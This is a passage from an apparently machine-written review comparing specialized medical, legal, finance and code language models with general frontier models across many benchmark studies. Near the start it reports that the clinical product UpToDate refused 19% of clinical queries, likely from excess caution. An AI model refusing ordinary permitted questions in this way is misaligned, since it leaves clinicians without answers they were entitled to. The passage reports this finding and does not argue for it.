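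UpToDate also refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the frontier models and OpenEvidence. It was probably too cautious on many of them, even though refusing can be the right response, because the frontier models answered nearly all the same queries and scored well. The refusals also make UpToDate's average score of 3.17 hard to interpret. If every refusal received the lowest possible score, its remaining answers averaged about 3.7, as high as any frontier model's. If refusals were left out, 3.17 is the average for the answers it did give.

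The study doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the gap. OpenEvidence says its product is a "conductor" that sends each question to one of several sub-specialist models, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that the company trained its own reasoning model. Neither account identifies the parent models or the training data. Both clinical products probably also depend heavily on retrieval, and one peer reviewer described them as retrieval systems designed for reference use. The frontier models also had web search turned on. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that scale and broad reasoning may matter more than medical tuning, but acknowledge that they can't determine why the products did worse.

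### Objections from reviewers and companies

The original manuscript had no human raters. One peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that another OpenAI model was being tested. The reviewer added that both tests were public, so frontier models might have seen the questions in training, which would inflate their scores. The reviewer also criticized the manuscript for drawing conclusions about whole categories of AI from two products and three models.

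Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 clinical queries, replacing the single grader with the panel of three and dropping the analysis by category. The reviewer replied that the grading was still circular, because the three judges were also among the models being tested, and that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary in the final version.

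The researchers did not resolve a complaint about unequal access. They queried the frontier models directly through programming interfaces but typed questions into the clinical products' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits can affect the answer. They said the products offered no public alternative. The reviewer also suggested matching the answers' length or format, but they declined, saying that doctors have to read whatever the product produces. Leaving the answers unmatched makes sense for judging a product, but it makes the scores less informative about the model's medical knowledge.

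OpenEvidence publicly attacked the article, alleging "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and asked the journal for a retraction and an apology, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company says the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing in-house product, and that the article followed its refusal. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, said the team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. The dispute can't be settled from the public record.

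Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* summarizes three methodological objections that OpenEvidence posted on LinkedIn. The company argued that other models had already seen common benchmark questions, that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, and that the researchers added the clinical queries only after reviewers had criticized the first two tests. To illustrate the style problem, it showed an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. The objections to MedQA and HealthBench have some force, and the peer reviewers had raised similar ones. But the timing of the third test is not a flaw, because the researchers added it to address the concern that models had already seen the questions, and they used queries that had never been public.

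Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in 2025. Having advertised that result, the company has a weaker case for dismissing exams when other models outscore it.

UpToDate complained that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full query set. Keeping it private protects the queries from ending up in training data, but also stops outsiders from checking whether the queries favoured one kind of system.

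### A preprint with the opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. The raters, 149 practising US physicians, saw only questions from their own specialty. They compared two unlabelled answers at a time and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called them equal.

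The table shows the main results as win differences, meaning the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. In these comparisons, the physicians saw the answers without citations.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +30.9 | +26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
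| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence helped design this study's data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. But none of the researchers works for the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognized or preferred its style. Physicians without accounts also favoured its accuracy, though by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

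Longer answers tended to win, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, which probably explains some of its poor results. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it led by 17 points on accuracy even when its answer was shorter. Individual judgements were again noisy. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-step scale only 74% to 77% of the time.

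The two studies may disagree partly because they used different questions. Vishwanath and colleagues used queries that clinicians had put to GPT, while Feng and colleagues used queries that clinicians had put to OpenEvidence. Doctors may bring each tool the questions they expect it to handle well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench and still reached opposite results. The panel of models in the *Nature Medicine* study rated the frontier models higher, whereas the physicians in the preprint preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy by 14.1 points.

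Differences in access and scoring probably matter too. Feng and colleagues had direct access to OpenEvidence's system, which avoided the formatting problems of copying answers from a website, and they displayed all answers in the same layout. They asked about sources and ease of verification, which suit a reference product, but not about clarity, where OpenEvidence had done worst in the earlier study. OpenEvidence may also have improved between February and June. Because the studies differ in so many ways, neither can show which difference reversed the result.

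Each study supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Vishwanath and colleagues show that clinicians at one hospital system who already use a GPT model would probably not get better answers by switching to either product. Feng and colleagues show that OpenEvidence handles its own users' questions very well, but they used little prompt engineering for the frontier models and acknowledge that better instructions might improve those models' answers.

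### Later evidence on graders and clinical use

If language models could grade medical answers reliably, independent groups could cheaply repeat such comparisons every time a product changed. Feng and colleagues tested whether they can by giving the three frontier models the same pairs of answers the physicians had seen. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the remaining systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings were negatively correlated with the physicians'. Combining the three models' rankings didn't help much, as the average correlation with the physicians' rankings was still about zero.

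*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no systematic tendency for frontier models to favor their own answers when judging four sets of clinical cases. However, the judges disagreed with one another even when they scored the same answers against the same criteria. On some tasks, the best judges agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other. On emergency cases, Claude's agreement with physicians was 91%, compared with 88% between physicians. But no single model matched physicians in this way on all five tasks. A panel of models is therefore a weak substitute for physicians unless someone has checked it on the same kind of question.

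OpenEvidence has since released newer models, and one of them, Darwin, answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly in the company's own tests in September 2026, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so they missed between two and six questions each, and MedQA can no longer separate the leading systems. The company also reported leads on harder tests, including 72.8% on MedXpertQA and 87.2% on NOHARM, which tests whether medical recommendations are safe, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study had pointed out an earlier NOHARM result that also put a medical system narrowly ahead of the best general model. Darwin was available only to selected partners as a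 research preview, so its scores don't describe what most doctors were using.

Exam questions also differ from what doctors ask in practice. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of an October 2026 *JAMA* study, reports on 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians. About a third concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, although most published evaluations focus on diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to notice. The study measured how clinicians used OpenEvidence's product, not how accurate its answers were, and three of the researchers work for the company.

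Some doctors already use the two kinds of system for different questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education and wasn't involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, said there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

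## What does the evidence from law and finance show?

Recent specialized legal models usually beat their parent models on tasks that resemble their training, and some small ones beat much larger general models on particular tests. Results in finance are less consistent. One finance model was better than its parent at finding errors in documents, while another model made from the same parent was worse. Most of these studies measure accuracy or judged answer quality, so they add little to the evidence on calibration and abstention.

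### Old and new legal models in China

ChJGBench contains 3,462 real Chinese criminal, civil and administrative cases. A model has to cite the statutes that apply, identify the disputed issues, justify a judgment and predict details such as the charge, the fine or the prison term. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it to test two older legal specialist models, several general models and new specialist models of their own. Scores run from 0 to 1.

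| Model | Type | Overall | Citing statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WisdomInterrogatory | Older legal specialist | 0.3728 | 0.158 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | Older legal specialist | 0.4482 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-8B | Small generalist | 0.6406 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Large generalist | 0.7293 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Large generalist | 0.7470 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | New legal specialist | 0.7786 | 0.689 |

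Comparing the older specialists with Gemini is a frontier comparison. Hu and colleagues didn't test either specialist's parent model, so the low scores don't show whether legal training helped or harmed the specialists. The researchers attribute the scores to outdated parent models, which is plausible because Qwen3-8B beat both specialists without any extra legal training. But Llama-3.1-8B, another small general model, scored only 0.3374, below both specialists.

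The new specialist can be compared with its own base model, Qwen3-8B. Legal training raised Qwen3-8B's overall score by 0.138 and more than doubled its score for citing statutes, which put it ahead of every general model in the study on both measures. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.3374 to 0.6452. However, Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so the specialist may not be ahead of newer frontier models.

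The training set for Chinese law had 2.73 million examples. The questions and answers came from court documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning that connected them. Ordinary SFT gives every token equal weight. If the reasoning takes 900 tokens and the answer takes 100, then 90% of the weight falls on the reasoning, even though a small mistake in the answer can matter most. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged the error over each part separately:

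$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is the average error per token in that part, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The team then applied RL, with a main reward for the final answer and a series of temporary rewards for things like citing statutes that exist. When a temporary reward stopped helping, they dropped it and went back to the best earlier version of the model.

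Ordinary supervised fine-tuning alone reached a score of 0.7399. Averaging the two parts separately raised it to 0.7667, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.012. So over 70% of the gain came from ordinary training on a very large number of relevant examples.

Several of the researchers also helped to create ChJGBench, so results on other tests are important. The specialist also improved on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark from a different group, but it led general models less consistently there. Its score for predicting the criminal charge rose from 0.537 to 0.666, ahead of Gemini's 0.637. Its score for finding the right statute rose from 0.792 to 0.848, slightly behind the 0.865 of Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model.

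In the study, Gemini 3 Pro also compared the models' legal reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's and chose the more factually correct version. Untuned Qwen3-8B won 16.5% of these comparisons and the specialist won 64.5%. Judged by Gemini, itself a language model, the specialist outperformed the model whose reasoning it had learned from. Gemini agreed with the combined human ratings 84% of the time.

LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal models from another team, shows similar gains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with the pretrained versions of Qwen3 and continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. They then used SFT on about 500,000 examples and RL on tasks that progressed from reciting statutes to drafting legal documents.

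The table compares the resulting model with the official Qwen3-8B, which started from the same pretrained model but went through its developer's general training instead, so the comparison is close to matched. It also includes two frontier models as of 2025, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-thinking (a general model with a trillion weights). JEC-QA comes from China's legal qualification exam, and LexEval covers a wider range of legal tasks. Scores are out of 100.

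| Model | JEC-QA | LexEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.61 | 60.06 |
| LegalOne-8B | 62.36 | 71.19 |
| GPT-5 | 59.35 | 71.78 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 65.34 | 72.81 |

LegalOne-8B gained almost 18 points on the exam and came close to models many times its size. The smallest version, with 1.7 billion weights, beat the official Qwen3 version only when it had continued pretraining before legal SFT. When the team applied legal SFT directly to the pretrained model, it scored 26.26 on JEC-QA, below the official version's 28.13. With continued pretraining first, it scored 39.78. The team suspects that the small model knew too little law to benefit from the worked examples alone.

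### The same parent can improve or get worse

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compare training data more directly in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions that a language model had written from German statutes. They kept the training settings fixed and changed only the data.

For the simple dataset, GPT-4 turned each passage into a few questions and answers. Many only tested knowledge of which section covers a topic. The graded dataset had four levels of difficulty, from explaining a clause to solving a dispute that involved several sections. A second model removed near-duplicates, unsupported answers, and questions that couldn't be answered from the statute, leaving 23,905 examples.

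The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4.1 judged the open answers.

| Model and training data | Open questions, web documents | Open questions, Civil Code | Multiple choice, web documents | Multiple choice, Civil Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama, simple data | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama, graded data | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
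| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma, simple data | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma, graded data | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.2 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 78.8 |

The simple data lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points, while the graded data raised it by 12.4 points. Both datasets covered German law and looked reasonable, so a developer could easily have chosen the harmful one. The experiment can't show whether the range of difficulty or the filtering mattered more, because only the graded data had both.

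Gemma's gain of almost 40 points on open questions about the Civil Code probably reflects more than added legal knowledge. The test used sections of the code that the training data left out, so the model couldn't have memorized them during fine-tuning, and its multiple-choice accuracy on the same code rose by only 8.1 points. Much of the larger gain may come from learning to give a short answer grounded in a cited section, which the judge could easily recognize as correct. That skill would still be useful to a lawyer.

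GPT-5 scored slightly below the tuned Gemma on those questions but 22.7 points above it on open questions about web documents, which contain more irrelevant text. The researchers limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning to make it more comparable with the smaller models, so the results understate what a law firm could get from GPT-5 at its normal settings.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *LEGALMIDM* that the format of training examples can matter too. They adapted Mi:dm 2.0, a model with 11.5 billion weights from the telecoms company KT, to Korean law, and compared three ways of training it on questions about statutes. Its accuracy on multiple-choice legal questions was 56% when it was trained to write out the relevant statute after its answer, 65% when the statute was included in the question, and 64% when the statute was left out. But training it to write out the statute gave the best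 word overlap with reference answers on document-based tasks. With only 100 test questions per task, the eight- or nine-point difference in accuracy could partly be due to chance.

### Does legal training damage general abilities?

The German study provides the best evidence here that fine-tuning need not weaken general ability, because Bashir and colleagues tested the original and tuned models on the same general benchmarks. After training on the graded data, Gemma gained 1.9 to 2.9 points on three sets of science questions and lost 0.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama's scores changed by −1.7 to +0.4 points. These changes are small compared with the gains on legal tasks.

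All four general tests were multiple-choice, however. The MeditronFO medical models described earlier declined most at following instructions, which multiple-choice tests barely measure. Bashir and colleagues therefore show that the models they tested kept their general knowledge, but not that they kept every ability users care about.

The evidence for LegalOne is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that their models preserve strong general capabilities, but they compare different stages of their own training and give no general test scores for the official Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter version scored higher after the full training sequence than after SFT alone, with 85.9 against 84.0 on grade-school mathematics and 73.2 against 60.6 on harder mathematics. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored lower on grade-school mathematics after the full sequence, with 49.58 against 62.62. The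 legal training may have weakened the smallest model's arithmetic, but without the official models' scores we can't tell how much any of the three models lost overall.

Like MedGemma's developers, Li and colleagues mixed in general data to limit such losses. They didn't have Qwen's original pretraining data, so they looked for text that the pretrained model could easily predict, assuming it resembled what the model had already learned. They trained mostly on this text while raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and then reduced the text's share to 20% of the mix.

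Jang and colleagues found that adding general data also improved results on the legal tasks themselves. Their continued pretraining combined about 0.8 billion tokens of legal text with 1.6 billion tokens of general Korean web text, and 70% of their instruction-tuning data was general. In both stages, models trained on the mixture did better on average than models trained on legal data alone. This may be because drafting a complaint or summarizing a judgment takes general reading and writing skills as well as legal knowledge. The general data may also have helped just by providing more training.

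### Finance models on unfamiliar tasks

Some models specialized for finance have done worse than general models on tasks that differed from their training. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from a sentence in a financial document, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a company with a falling market share and rising costs is probably under financial pressure, even if the document doesn't use those words. The test has 3,304 pairs labelled by finance experts.

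The results are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for the three possible answers and are given here out of 100.

| Model | Type | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B | Finance specialist | 23.20 |
| FinMA-30B | Finance specialist | 29.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Older generalist | 34.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer small generalist | 71.79 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Small classifier trained on this task | 74.57 |
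| Llama 3.1 70B | Large generalist | 78.62 |

Random guessing would score about 33 on this test, and answering "follows" every time would score about 19. Llama-2-7B-chat scored barely above chance, and both FinMA models scored below it. The FinMA models also failed to produce meaningful responses when the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning first. This suggests that they had trouble with an unfamiliar instruction, and the test can't measure how much finance they knew.

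Magomere and colleagues treat Llama-2-7B-chat as the parent of FinMA-7B, which would make this a matched comparison, but the FinMA family probably came from the original Llama. It includes a 30-billion-parameter model, and Meta released Llama 2 only with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The comparison still shows that both specialists generalized badly, but it isn't clean evidence that financial tuning caused the problem.

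RoBERTa-Large is a descendant of BERT with only 355 million weights. After training on 16,200 examples of this exact task, it beat Llama 3.1 8B and came within about four points of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training. A bank that needs to make one type of judgment millions of times could reasonably prefer the small classifier, though it would be useless for almost anything else.

The study also includes a better-matched test of training on financial text. FiLM is a version of RoBERTa-Base with continued pretraining on more than a billion tokens of financial documents. After both models were trained on the task, FiLM scored almost the same as RoBERTa-Base (70.11 versus 69.78).

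Finding mistakes in documents is harder and closer to what a financial reviewer does. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, collected 973 recent financial documents, nearly all in Chinese, and had GPT-4o insert errors, which human experts then checked. Some errors were simple, such as an impossible date. Others required comparing distant parts of a document, such as a claim of 10.9% growth when a later table gives 5.7%. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

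| Model | Type | All errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Parent of both specialists | 9.85 | 3.79 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance specialist | 3.19 | 0.95 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Finance specialist | 15.81 | 8.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Newer generalist | 17.44 | 8.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Newer generalist | 39.99 | 27.96 |
| GPT-4o | Larger generalist | 48.34 | 38.00 |

In the matched comparison, DianJin-R1-7B improved on its parent by about six points, while Fin-R1 fell by nearly seven. Both had learned to reason through financial problems, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee a gain or a loss. Both specialists were far behind Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size. GPT-4o did best, but it may have had an advantage in finding errors that it had inserted. The tests date from May 2025, and GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model. The human reviewers scored 63.63.

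DianJin-R1's improvement is consistent with its developers' report of gains on both financial and general reasoning tests. Agentar-Fin-R1, another finance model that reasons before answering, also improved on both, according to its developers. These models are counterexamples to the idea that specialization always makes a model narrower. But DianJin-R1's parent was not a reasoning model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to reason at length rather than from the financial content. A fairer test would compare DianJin-R1 with a copy of its parent given the same amount of reasoning training on general problems.

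Training on the task itself worked much better than training on finance in general. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on more documents with inserted errors raised its F1 on the error test from 43.15 to 53.85, and its score for spotting contradictory dates or periods from 46.07 to 67.32. Its scores on five other measures of financial ability changed by no more than about two points. However, the training and test errors came from the same process, so the model may have partly learned what GPT-4o's inserted errors look like, and it might do less well on mistakes made by accountants.

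### Recalling facts and working through accounts

*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 14,855 business questions to examine more closely what financial tuning improves. It compares Llama3-8B with two versions of the model, each fine-tuned on a different public collection of financial instructions. The first two rows below are percentages. In the last two, higher scores are better, and the best general models scored close to 5 on the benchmark's open questions.

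| Finance questions | Llama3-8B | Tuned on Sujet-Finance-Instruct | Tuned on Finance-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct choice | 38.89 | 51.23 | 37.96 |
| Several correct choices | 14.55 | 26.97 | 11.21 |
| Questions about tables | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.11 |
| Open questions | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.56 |

Tuning on the first dataset raised scores on both types of choice question by about 12 points but barely changed scores on tables or open questions. Hao and colleagues conclude that tuning helped the model remember facts but did little for deeper reasoning. The results fit that conclusion, but the question format may explain some of the difference, since a model can get better at selecting an option without knowing more finance. Tuning on the second dataset lowered all four scores, even though its name indicates 500,000 examples, compared with 177,000 for the first. Even the better tuned model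 scored far below the leading general models, which reached about 80% accuracy on the benchmark's finance questions.

*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models can calculate financial measures from full-length company statements of up to about 32,000 tokens. Suppose a company reports revenue of 560 million yuan for the first half of the year and 900 million for the first nine months. Its third-quarter revenue is 340 million, but a model may answer 900 million because that figure appears in the third-quarter statement. In other questions, a necessary report is missing, and the correct response is to say that there isn't enough information.

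Even a strong general model often failed at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 70.70% of the table tasks correctly when the question included the relevant formulas, and 38.22% when it didn't. One wrong number makes the whole table count as wrong, but the drop shows that the model often couldn't work out which figures to combine. A model specialized for finance therefore has plenty of room to improve on general models.

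Fine-tuning on data made for this test achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Without formulas, it improved accuracy by 8.54% on questions asking for one number and by 3.82% on tables, or about six more correct tables out of 157. These gains are disappointing given that more than 67,000 training examples were available. Tong and colleagues find that models that can do an isolated calculation often take shortcuts when filling in a whole table, such as copying a number from the wrong column.

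### Which tasks gain

Fine-tuning produced the clearest gains on recall and fixed formats. The legal version of Qwen3-8B gained 0.374 on citing statutes but only 0.016 on predicting how much one party must pay another, and Gemini 3 Pro remained ahead of it on payments, fines and prison terms. LegalMidm, the tuned Korean model, improved on its parent from 23.4 to 37.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It had learned to write documents that look like the references, but its quality score from a GPT-4o judge rose much less, from 6.99 to 7.65. It also scored far higher than general models with 27 to 70 billion weights on word overlap, but almost the same on judged quality.

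Classification improves when the training covers the same labels as the test, as it did for RoBERTa-Large and for predicting criminal charges.

The legal studies show that specialized training can improve multi-step reasoning, although BizCompass and the test on company accounts suggest otherwise. LegalOne-8B led Qwen3-8B by 20.7 points on exam questions that require analysing a case, compared with 14.8 points on questions that test knowledge. On a US tax-calculation task, Qwen3-8B had an error of 8.09, and the specialist that Hu and colleagues made from it had an error of 1.75, although DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.25. Both specialists were trained on long worked examples of legal reasoning, so their training covered applying rules as well as recalling them.

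Error detection also improved by more than ten points when the training included it. Whether a model was trained on something close to the task predicts its performance better than whether the task requires recall or reasoning. Without such training, more training in the same field is a poor guide to how the model will perform. For example, DianJin-R1-7B improved at finding errors, Fin-R1 scored two-thirds lower than its parent model, whose score was already low, and the FinMA models did worse than random guessing on a task that a small classifier could learn from 16,200 examples.

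## Does specializing in code carry the same cost?

Models seem to lose little general knowledge when trained broadly on code, and they may get better at mathematics. The evidence for this small loss comes mostly from small models and multiple-choice tests. Narrow training is riskier. Models tuned on one company's code got much better at completing that code but much worse at solving ordinary programming problems.

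### Why code might be different

Code is far more plentiful than most specialist text. The code model DeepSeek-Coder was trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, according to *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). That is about 20 times what LegalOne's developers used for continued pretraining.

Developers can also check code by running it. Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, had a language model turn raw material into programming problems, each with step-by-step reasoning and three candidate solutions with tests. They ran each candidate, kept the first that passed its tests, and discarded the problem if none passed. No one can check a legal opinion or a diagnosis this easily. But the same model wrote the solutions and the tests, so a solution based on a misreading of the problem could still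 pass. Code that passes its tests can also be insecure, and training on insecure code can cause trouble well outside programming.

Training on code may help a model learn to reason. Programs break problems into explicit steps, and a model that learns to write such steps might also work step by step on other tasks.

### Does training on code help or harm other abilities?

*Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, December 2025) seems to support this. In the study, CodeLlama-34B, a code model from Meta, beat the best general model by 4.8 to 11.7 points on five tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. However, its closest rivals on those tests were Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the largest general model in the study had 13 billion weights. With more than four times as many weights as its closest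 rivals, CodeLlama-34B could have won even if training on code had made it worse than its parent, a comparison the study didn't make.

Even the direction of the result is uncertain. The summary table gives absolute differences, which don't show whether the code models or the general models scored higher. Das and colleagues conclude elsewhere that code models "in general fail at mathematical reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with those models having an 11-point lead in mathematics.

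Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled test in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They collected 120,000 coding instructions with answers in ten programming languages, and 120,000 English instructions that involved no coding. They then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on the code, the English or an equal mixture, and also tested each model without fine-tuning. The English examples control for the effect of extra training, as the Wikipedia text did in the legal study by Zheng and colleagues.

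Across 14 starting models, either the code version or the mixed version did best on 64% of language tasks, 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and all code-generation tasks. The 64% figure is weaker than it looks because two of the four versions had trained on code, so one of them would come first about half the time by chance, and more often if the untuned model rarely won. The result for mathematics is more convincing. The percentages also include wins for the mixed version, so they don't establish that training on code alone was harmless, although a higher share of code generally improved results.

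The team also damaged the code to find out which parts help. Changing its structure, such as by removing all the spaces and line breaks, usually hurt performance more than renaming variables or shuffling comments, especially on mathematics and code. Outside code generation, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and flowcharts often worked as well as real code. The benefit may therefore come from seeing problems laid out in orderly steps, which other kinds of training data could also provide. The study involved 3,331 experiments. Because the small models often failed to write code that would run, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the code-generation answers. It had also written the code answers used in training, so it may have favoured models that had learned its style.

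Abed and colleagues made a matched comparison by fine-tuning Phi-2, a general model with 2.7 billion weights, on 25,000 of their checked problems. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python programs, and the other tests cover common sense, pronouns and academic knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-2 after training on code |
|---|---|---|
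| HumanEval | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| MBPP | 62.7 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag | 55.88 | 55.50 |
| WinoGrande | 75.93 | 76.01 |
| MMLU | 54.37 | 54.14 |

When Abed and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 for code, it gained ten points on HumanEval and its general scores barely changed. Bashir and colleagues found something similar with German law. Both studies measured general ability with multiple-choice tests, which barely measure how well a model follows instructions. Abed and colleagues also used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, which may have limited the loss of general ability.

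### Training on one company's code

Companies often want a narrower model that knows their own code. Wang and colleagues studied this at the Tencent department that runs WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. They fine-tuned six code models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 120,000 internal C++ files. Because the models already specialized in code, the experiment shows what happens when they are specialized further.

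In the main test, a model received 20 lines of company code and had to write the next line. The researchers also compared each model with its parent on public tests. The table shows averages for the six models. The translation scores measure similarity to a reference answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Next line of company code, exact match | 24.79 | 44.20 |
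| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 44.72 | 33.95 |
| Predicting a program's output | 36.64 | 34.25 |
| Working out a program's input | 28.71 | 27.15 |
| Translating C# to Java | 45.72 | 45.02 |
| Translating Java to C# | 35.09 | 35.60 |

Tuning raised accuracy on the company's code by 19 points but lowered the HumanEval score by almost 11 points, about a quarter of its original value. Scores on the two tests of reasoning about code fell much less, and translation scores hardly changed. The tuned model would be much better at completing lines of WeChat code but probably worse at writing a new tool from a description.

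The damage varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B dropped from 46.34 to 21.95 on HumanEval, while DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B dropped only from 31.10 to 29.27. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B even improved on both reasoning tests. The study also reports a loss on MBPP, but that result is best ignored because two models have identical tuned scores and the stated average doesn't match the individual figures.

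The reason HumanEval scores fell most is less clear. The training files were in C++, while HumanEval tests Python. The models also practised continuing existing files rather than writing programs from descriptions. Either difference may explain the drop, but the experiment didn't test them separately. A company might see a smaller drop if it mixed ordinary programming problems into the training.

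Retrieval worked better than tuning on the company's own code. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and gave each model five similar pieces of company code, chosen by a simple keyword search, exact matches rose to 53.76%. Combining retrieval with tuning gave 57.43%. But retrieval made the prompts longer, which cut processing speed from about 4,000 tokens a second to under 900, and programmers expect completions to appear almost at once. Wang and colleagues still recommend retrieval when a model also has to handle other kinds of work.

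### When the parent already knows the material

Narrow tuning can fail even on the material it targets. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a program and predict its memory use or speed. They scored its predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the programs perfectly and around 0 if its order is no better than random.

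The model had already trained on millions of programs. When the researchers tuned it further on 1,024 examples from a single language and tested it on that language, the correlation fell from 0.730 to 0.595 for C++ and from 0.637 to 0.448 for Python. The correlation fell for all nine ordinary languages they tried, and very slightly for Triton, a language for programming graphics processors.

The same amount of tuning helped a lot where the model had seen little training data. The model also predicted the accuracy of neural networks from descriptions of their designs. Two families of designs, ENAS and Amoeba, made up only 0.08% of its earlier training data. Tuning on about 1,000 examples raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.516 for ENAS and from 0.045 to 0.501 for Amoeba. MedGemma similarly gained more on medical images than on medical text.

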